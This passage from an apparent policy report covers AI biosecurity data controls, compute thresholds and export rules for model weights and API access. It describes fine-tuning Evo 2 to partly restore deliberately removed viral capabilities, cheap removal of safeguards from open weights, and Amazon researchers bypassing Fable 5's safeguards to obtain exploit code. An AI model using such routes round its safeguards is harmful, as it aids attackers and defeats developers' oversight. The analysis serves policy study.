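The July 2026 policy would close only part of this gap. The policy's seven outcomes include generating or reconstituting an extinct agent, so a federally funded scientist proposing the same experiment today would at least have to assess whether the consequences could be serious. A company with no federal funding could still do the work and submit it to a journal.

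The horsepox and bird flu cases also show how much the timing of the first objection matters. By the time NSABB saw the bird flu papers, Fouchier had finished the experiments and announced the main result. The board concluded that officials should identify such risks early in a project instead of waiting for a manuscript. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a review before or during training, when nobody outside the company has the weights.

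### AI models trained on biological data

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Scientists use them to predict the effect of a mutation or to design new proteins. In February 2025, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released the weights, code and training data for one such model, Evo 2. The developers had removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals and plants, from the training data so that the model would perform poorly on those viruses.

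In 2024 EvolutionaryScale published the weights of a small version of ESM3, an earlier protein model, and offered larger versions through an API. It had filtered the small version's training data to remove viral sequences and sequences associated with the select agent list, which was written to control physical samples in laboratories.

Leaving data out of training does not stop others from adding it later. In a 2025 study, James Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans and partly restored the abilities its developers had tried to leave out. The improvement was modest. On one prediction task, the altered model scored 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the sequences were in public databases, so anyone with the weights and enough skill could try the same thing.

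This weakness led a group that included Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins to propose limits on access to the data. Their scale of "Biosecurity Data Levels", published in *Science* in February 2026, is modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Most biological data would remain open. Access would be stricter for data that could teach a model how genetic changes make a pathogen more dangerous, and scientists would have to work with the most sensitive data in secure computing environments. The scheme would be most effective for data that nobody has published yet, since published viral genomes are already on computers around the world.

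Other proposals concern access to the finished models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has promoted "managed access", under which developers match the controls on a biological design tool to its risks. Anyone could download a harmless tool, while a riskier one might be available only to users whose identity and purpose the developer had checked. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), makes separate recommendations for biological data and biological AI tools. The distinction matters because restricting new data can affect only models that developers have yet to train, whereas access controls can also cover a finished model if its weights are still private.

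Vetting readers proved impractical for the bird flu papers, partly because officials had a few months to invent a system and get the details to experts in many countries. Vetting would be easier for a developer that already runs its model through an API, but it would still need to decide who qualifies. A strict test could exclude capable scientists in poorer countries who lack the backing of a well-known institution.

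The US government has so far adopted little of this. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ training operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The July 2026 policy requires neither graded access nor reporting for such models. The government instead promises that an interagency group will monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects outright. The policy's funding ban can cover a plan to make a dangerous virus designed by a model, but purely computational work, including building the model, remains permitted unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.

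## Compute and capability thresholds in AI rules

Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York all chose training compute as the way to identify the most powerful AI models before anyone had tested them. AI companies' own safety policies rely instead on tests of what a model can do, and in June 2026 the US government adopted that approach for a voluntary review.

### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate multiplies the number of parameters, N, by the number of tokens in the training data, D, and then by six:

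C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about four more.

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

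6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Meta's technical report gives the same total. That total is almost four times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations but only a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold that US rules have used.

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the formula uses the number of parameters active per token rather than the total. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a third of the EU threshold. Using the total would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

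The estimate also leaves out any computation beyond processing a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the better ones. Generating each token of these attempts takes about two operations per parameter, even when the attempt teaches the model nothing, and the developer has to add these operations separately.

### The 2023 US order

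President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Biological models are usually much smaller than language models, so they would have fallen below the general threshold.

Companies above either threshold had to report their safety test results, who held their models' weights, and how they protected those weights. They did not need permission to train or release a model, and a developer planning to publish its weights had the same duties as one that kept them private. The order left the question of open release to a separate study. The resulting NTIA report recommended in 2024 that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not yet restrict their release.

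The Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. State laws still use the 10²⁶ figure, as did the 2025 US rule on unpublished model weights until officials abandoned it.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives basic duties to developers of all general-purpose models and stricter ones to developers of models with "systemic risk". According to European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

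A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model lacks the abilities of the most advanced models despite reaching the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its benchmark results and number of users.

The Act exempts developers from writing technical documentation for regulators and business customers if they release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence and publish information about its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

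This exemption no longer applies if the model has systemic risk. The developer then has to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, as it would if it sold access through an API. Similarly, the old US encryption rule stopped exempting publicly available mass-market software once its key exceeded 64 bits. However, under the code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025, developers must secure a model's weights only until they publish or delete them.

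The Commission reads "free and open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it limits users to research or makes companies above a certain size seek separate permission. Llama 3.1's licence requires such permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Meta could not have claimed the exemption even for a small version. The same clause might not matter under US export law, where the test is whether people may pass the material on.

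Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model could in theory become responsible for the result. The Commission's guidelines set the cut-off at one third of the compute used to train the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning the whole model on 10 million tokens of harmful examples would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹, roughly 500,000 times less. The cut-off exempts thousands of small businesses from regulation, but it also exempts people who remove a model's safeguards, which takes far less compute.

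The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can demand information, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model, which would end API access but would not remove copies already downloaded. Models already on the market in August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

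### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish a report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These larger developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

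SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available to others for modification or copying, so publishing the weights triggers the same report as offering the model through an API. The safety framework has to address security only for "unreleased" weights.

The law counts both the original training and later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large training run into two smaller ones. However, the wording leaves it unclear whether a small company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model takes on the duties of a frontier developer. The EU's one-third rule settles that question.

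New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the text closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

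| Rule | Compute threshold | Treatment of open weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Same reporting duties as closed models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk | Partial exemption, which lapses at systemic risk | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | No exemption | In force since January 2026 |
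| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | No general exemption | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

None of these rules requires a developer to get a licence before publishing weights. A company above every threshold in the table can still publish its weights if it does the required testing and paperwork.

### Why compute drifts from capability

DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and took less than a tenth of the compute to train. It scored higher on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own comparison, but the EU's compute-based presumption covered only the Llama model.

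Better algorithms explain much of this. More efficient model designs and cleaner training data let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵ about 27 months later. The study measured how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may improve at a different pace.

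A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. Better algorithms let developers train capable models with less compute, so more of those models fall below the threshold. Cheaper chips also lead developers to use more compute on ordinary models, which then exceed it. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models but miss more of the capable ones. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without new legislation, and from 2027 a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions.

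Distillation lets a developer train a strong model at much lower cost. A smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher" and becomes more capable than one would expect from its own training compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on examples prepared with its much larger R1, and the student solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. A base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning solved 47 per cent.

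New York's legislators addressed this problem in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Applying such a clause requires knowing where the distilled model's training examples came from, which is hard to establish when the developer is abroad or collected the examples through ordinary API accounts.

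Users can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work for longer. In 2026, AISI found that raising an AI agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its progress through attacks on simulated networks by up to 59 per cent. An API provider can cap how long its model works on a task, but someone who has downloaded the weights is limited only by the hardware they can afford.

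Compute remains useful as a first filter because few models are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it would fail badly if regulators treated low compute as proof that a model is safe.

### Thresholds set by tests of ability

The large AI companies define their thresholds by the harm a model could help someone do. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys such a model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written comparable policies.

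Developers can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they test models on some of the tasks involved. They usually start with cheap automated tests, such as questions about laboratory problems or exercises in breaking into practice systems. They use versions of the model that don't refuse requests, and give them tools and repeated attempts. If the scores approach those of experts, the developer may run an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. A group of senior staff then reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold.

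Anthropic ran such a trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the company's system card, those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average and those with the model scored 63 per cent, about two and a half times as high, with a margin of 13 points either way on each average. Anthropic had previously estimated that a fivefold improvement would mean significant extra risk. The result was well short of that, but the company decided it could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help. It released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards for models above the threshold, although it had not established that the model was above it.

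OpenAI made a similar choice in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definite proof that the model met the definition. Both companies require proof of safety before they exempt a model from safeguards, as the select agent rules do for weak strains. This approach is less convenient for the developer and means some customers are wrongly refused, but the developer can relax the safeguards later.

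Google DeepMind deals with uncertainty by setting an alert threshold below the critical level, which gives it time to test further and prepare safeguards. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but after further study the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

Testers can use sampling error to estimate how far below the threshold a model should score. Model X, the imaginary hacking model, completed 52 of 100 tasks, and the threshold was 50. If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be between 42 and 62 per cent. To be fairly confident that a model's true rate is below 50 per cent, a tester would want a score of about 40 or less. More tasks would narrow the range, but they would not correct for testers'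 failure to draw out the model's full ability.

A developer that plans to publish weights has to test more than the version it intends to release. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that even this version did not reach the High threshold. If the result had been uncertain, OpenAI would have had to delay the release for more testing or accept the risk, because it could not have published the weights under provisional safeguards and tightened them later, as it could with an API.

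One weakness of these policies as regulation is that the company that writes the threshold also runs the tests, interprets them and can revise the policy. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and penalises those that fail to follow them, but it lets each company choose its own threshold.

### The voluntary US review

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, set the federal government's own capability threshold. Models such as Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, had alarmed officials that spring. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the order was a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had rejected in May, hours before he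 was due to sign it.

The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The text does not mention training compute or open weights. It states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models.

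A secret threshold makes it harder for developers to tailor their training to the test and for attackers to learn which abilities worry the government. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply it evenly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that the government could widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

Officials met the deadline but did not publish the framework. A White House official confirmed to Axios that it was complete (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Nearly everything known about its contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about briefings for AI companies on 4 August.

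Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. It also reported that the framework excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Wall Street Journal, 2026) described the test as state-of-the-art performance on hacking benchmarks and reported that the exemption covers open models made by US companies. By both accounts, a US company can publish weights without the review. It is less clear whether the framework treats foreign open models differently, though this may matter little in practice. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one lobbyist said that a voluntary cooperation scheme was never the right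 tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

If "state-of-the-art" means close to the best model available, the threshold rises whenever a better model appears. A model that needs review in August could be exempt a year later, even though it is just as capable of attacking a hospital's network. A fixed score, like the one for Model X, would avoid this problem but would eventually cover most new models.

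The government has not explained the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested two reasons. One is that officials want American companies to compete with China's open models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has given this some support by saying that the administration is keen to build up US open-source AI. The other is that users can strip the safeguards from open weights anyway. This is a poor reason to skip a capability test, because a model's underlying abilities matter more once its safeguards can be removed.

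There is also dispute over how voluntary the review is for closed models. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that a company that has seen a rival punished cannot freely refuse. The order's promise not to create a licence doesn't answer this argument, because it limits only what that section authorises, not the government's other powers.

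The exemption for open models may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials told companies at the August briefing they were considering adding open-weight models. An unnamed senior official had also left room in July for separate action on Chinese open models, according to Semafor. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the public did not know which models it covered.

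On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord that includes independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump also plans to create a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

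## The 2025 US rule on unpublished model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the first US export control written for model weights. It covered the most advanced closed-weight models and exempted open-weight models. It would also have freed closed models from control once a developer released a more powerful open-weight model. BIS never enforced the framework and repealed it in November 2026.

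Most of the framework concerned AI chips. BIS included model weights because a rival that copies a model's design still cannot use the model without its weights, and needs thousands of advanced chips to train its own. Weights are also easy to copy, so a single leak could permanently give a terrorist group the model's full abilities.

### What entry 4E091 covered

Entry 4E091 of the Commerce Control List covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated compute as a reasonable stand-in for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It chose 10²⁶ because it thought a lower threshold would achieve nothing. Companies already stored weaker models all over the world, and foreign suppliers offered similar ones.

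Developers had to count the compute used for the original training and all later training, including fine-tuning, but not for collecting and cleaning data. A technical note to the entry derives the 6 × N × D estimate that developers commonly use.

Another note dealt with distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the new model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model too. Suppose a company spent 2 × 10²⁵ operations training a small model, mostly on private answers from its own closed model, which had taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The small model's total would be at least 1.4 × 10²⁶, over the threshold of 10²⁶. If the answers had come from an open-weight model instead,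 that model's training would not have counted, and the small model's total would probably have stayed well below the threshold.

### Who could receive controlled weights

Exporting 4E091 weights to any country required a licence. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, which reproduces most of the regulatory text, BIS would normally refuse one if the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed allies and partners. Those 18 included Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, but not India, Brazil or Poland, a NATO member.

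An exception let companies headquartered in the listed places receive weights without applying for a licence. The location of the headquarters mattered more than where the company stored the weights, so a British company could have kept them in its data centre in Brazil. A Brazilian company could not have used the exception to receive them in London. Nobody could use it to send weights to Macau or to countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

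To protect the weights, the recipient also had to keep them on devices that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the recipient could allow access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For a file the size of the 756-gigabyte copy of GLM-5.3, this restriction would apply to any connection faster than about 48 kilobytes per second.

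Laboratories employ many foreign engineers, and showing them controlled technology can count as an export, known as a deemed export. The framework exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the listed places. An Indian engineer on the permanent staff of a Californian laboratory could have worked with the weights without a licence, but the exemption did not cover a visiting researcher.

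The control also applied to weights that had never been in the United States. A model trained abroad became subject to US rules if it met the 4E091 definition and its developer had used advanced chips subject to the EAR. BIS adapted an older rule about foreign factories, treating the data centre as the factory and the weights as its product. A French company that trained a large enough model in Paris on such chips would have needed US permission to send the weights to a customer in India. The rule would still have applied if the company had finished the training on other chips.

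The framework added no restrictions on using a model through an API, so the Indian customer could still have bought access while the weights stayed in Paris.

### How open models could move the threshold

Two notes to entry 4E091 tied the control to open release. Both relied on the EAR's general definition of published material.

Note 2 exempted a closed model from control if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than would be needed to match the most advanced published model. Officials were to identify that published model by combining widely used benchmarks, then work out how many operations a developer would need to build an equally capable model using the most efficient published methods. This number, *T*, may differ from the compute that the open model's developer actually used.

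Note 1 left published weights uncontrolled, along with versions of them that had been trained further, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of *T*, whichever was higher. The framework's introduction gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the control-list entry has 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold.

The notes and the 10²⁶ threshold together give two limits:

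Closed models were controlled from: the higher of 10²⁶ and *T*

Further training allowed on open weights: the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 0.25 × *T*

A developer could rely on official guidance about *T*, once there was any, or ask BIS to classify its model.

### Two worked cases

Suppose first that *T* is 4 × 10²⁵, close to the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Then suppose a much larger release raises *T* to 4 × 10²⁶. For simplicity, assume training each open model also took *T* operations.

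| | *T* = 4 × 10²⁵ | *T* = 4 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent of *T* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Further training allowed under Note 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Closed models controlled from | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ |

For the smaller open model, a quarter of *T* is below the fixed figure, so the fixed figure applies. Exceeding it would not by itself have brought the new version under control, because the total would be just over 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations and entry 4E091 covered nothing below 10²⁶. A company could therefore have added almost 6 × 10²⁵ operations before it might have needed a licence. The fixed limit would matter only for open models trained with more than 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, because an extra 2.5 × 10²⁵ would take only those models past 10²⁶.

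With the larger open model, a quarter of *T* is 10²⁶, so a company could have added that much training, for a total of 5 × 10²⁶, without a licence. The model's release would also have ended the control on closed models between 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶, so one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have needed a licence the day before the release but not after it.

### What a single release could undo

Because Note 2 did not require the published model to be American, a Chinese company could have released a model strong enough to lift the control on several US companies' closed models at once. Those US companies could then have sent their weights abroad, even to China, without a licence under this entry. Separate restrictions on military users and blacklisted companies would still have applied.

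BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal or smuggle a closed model when a better one was free. That is persuasive if the open model is better at everything, but the comparison in Note 2 used average performance on general benchmarks. Suppose Model X, the imaginary model that completes 52 of 100 hacking tasks, is closed and took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Another company publishes a model that writes and reasons better and raises *T* to 3 × 10²⁶, but completes only 40 of the hacking tasks. The rule would no longer control Model X, even though attackers would still have good reason to want it. Officials could have avoided this by comparing models separately on each dangerous ability, but they would have had to run many more tests.

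*T* was also meant to stay fixed as training methods improved, because BIS wanted developers to be certain that a model it had exempted would stay exempt. But new closed models just below *T* would have become steadily more capable. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, a closed model trained 16 months after the open release could match one that would have needed four times as much compute at the time of the release, and it would still have been exempt.

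Even posting stolen weights on a public website might have raised the threshold, since those weights appear to count as published. The security guidelines for data centres, however, made an exception only for "intentional publication" of weights.

Few releases would have had such large effects, however, because *T* depended on the most efficient published methods. DeepSeek-V3, released the month before the framework, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If it was then the most advanced published model and DeepSeek's technical report counted as a published method, *T* was no higher than that, and Note 2 freed no closed models. To free many of them, a release would have had to perform at a level that took a great deal of compute to reach even with the most efficient published methods. Oddly, a developer that released its weights but kept an efficient training method secret could have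 raised *T* further than one that published both.

### The older idea of foreign availability

Note 2 resembles the older principle of foreign availability, under which an export control loses its purpose when foreign buyers can get a comparable item outside the United States in large enough quantities to defeat the control. Officials traditionally assessed such claims one item at a time. President Clinton's 1996 order exempted encryption from these assessments, so companies could not use foreign availability to free DES from control.

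BIS used much the same reasoning when it left models below 10²⁶ uncontrolled, but Note 2 differed from the older principle by counting only published weights, regardless of their country of origin. An American open-weight model could trigger it, since foreign buyers can download the file too. Private sales of equally good weights by a foreign company could not, though under the older principle they could have been a reason to lift the control on US competitors. Note 2 also needed no test of quantity, because anyone can copy a published file without limit.

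### Why BIS spared open weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers kept their better methods secret. It also thought the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could study the safety of open models and build defences against cyberattacks, small companies could adapt the models to specialised uses such as translation, and governments could examine them for dangers.

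The first two reasons depended on the state of the technology in January 2025. The comparison with closed models is less reassuring now that open models include GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai delayed releasing because of the model's hacking ability. The argument about research and small businesses has lasted better, because open weights are useful to both even when a model is powerful. But that argument depends on the benefits outweighing the risks, which could change if a model were dangerous enough. BIS did not rule out controlling open weights in the future, and it promised to keep monitoring their risks.

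The exemption also relied on developers' commercial interests to discourage publication. A US company that could not get a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could lawfully have published them for everyone, though few would give away such a valuable model to reach that customer.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had told officials not to enforce it. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the department also planned a formal notice of repeal and a replacement rule.

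Both took much longer than expected. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. According to its official description, the rule would have rescinded only "portions" of the framework's changes.

The control on weights therefore remained in the regulations. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on 12 May by GAO, the congressional watchdog, concluded that the framework was still legally in effect and that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to assess their exposure, since the government has five years to bring a case and a later administration might take a different view of enforcement.

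A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that BIS formally repealed the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule restores earlier licence requirements for chips. The rule also restricts data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, which makes it harder for those companies to train models on chips they cannot import.

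If the repeal covered the whole framework, the Commerce Control List no longer has an entry specifically for model weights. The Commerce Department can still apply export controls to particular models, as it did in June 2026 with a directive on two Anthropic models.

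## Whether API access is an export

From 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies that letting customers use software remotely, as they do through an API, was not an export, because the customers never received the software. In June 2026, the Commerce Department treated access to two of Anthropic's models as an export, and the company switched both off worldwide.

### Three opinions on cloud computing

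In October 2008 an unnamed company asked BIS whether the EAR covered renting out computing power over the internet. Its customers stored data on the machines or ran programs that the company could not see. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that the service itself fell outside the EAR because the provider was not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask its customers' nationality.

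Under the opinion, a provider that also sent customers controlled software, or unpublished instructions for using the service, was still exporting those items. A US person also needed a licence to provide a service they knew would directly help somebody make chemical or biological weapons, even if the service was otherwise outside the EAR. Knowing included being aware of a high probability that it would help.

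BIS also considered who exports the results when a foreign customer retrieves them. It reasoned that the customer gets the main benefit but cannot be the exporter, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. The provider was not normally the exporter either, so the transfer apparently had no exporter. The position changes if the customer is American. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) gave the example of a US company that uploads controlled data, which somebody in India then downloads, and expected the government to hold the company responsible.

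A second opinion, in January 2011, considered cloud providers whose foreign IT staff might see controlled technology that customers had uploaded. BIS decided that the provider was not an exporter and so could not make a deemed export. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that the deemed export rule exists to cover people who give foreigners access without exporting anything in the ordinary sense. The opinion concerned customers' technology, so it would not have helped an AI company whose foreign engineers work with the company's own weights.

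The third opinion covers the service most like an API. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considered online stores whose customers use a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. Some of these programs contained strong encryption, and a company asked BIS whether certain foreign governments needed a licence to use them. BIS answered that they did not if the server was in the United States, because the user sent data to the server and received processed data back, so the software itself was not exported. The same software could therefore need a licence as a download but not as an online service.

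In the 2009 case, customers ran their own work on rented machines. In the 2014 case, the seller supplied the program, much as an AI company supplies the model. But the 2014 opinion included the remark that "there may be export of technology in this context". A server's answer can contain controlled information even if the program that produced it stays on the server.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), companies relied widely on these opinions, and all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

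### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials learned of the report and, according to Mitchell, tried unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pause the release.

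On Friday 12 June, at 5.21 pm, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports, and it takes effect at once without public consultation. This one required a licence to send either model abroad or release it to any foreign person, including those Anthropic employed in the United States. It did not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons.

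Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that people open accounts with an email address and can disguise their location with a virtual private network. Export controls had also given cloud companies little reason to build a nationality check, since BIS had told them in 2009 that they did not need to ask about nationality.

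The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, this bypass added very little risk. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and its comparison covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, not what a more persistent attacker might get.

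On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex. Mayer Brown adds that the exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The controls on Fable 5 remained, so for a few days nobody could use it, although selected organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. This makes some sense, because a provider that knows its customers can rely less on the model refusing requests.

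Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what the company had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep these commitments. The company had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

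### What the government asked of OpenAI

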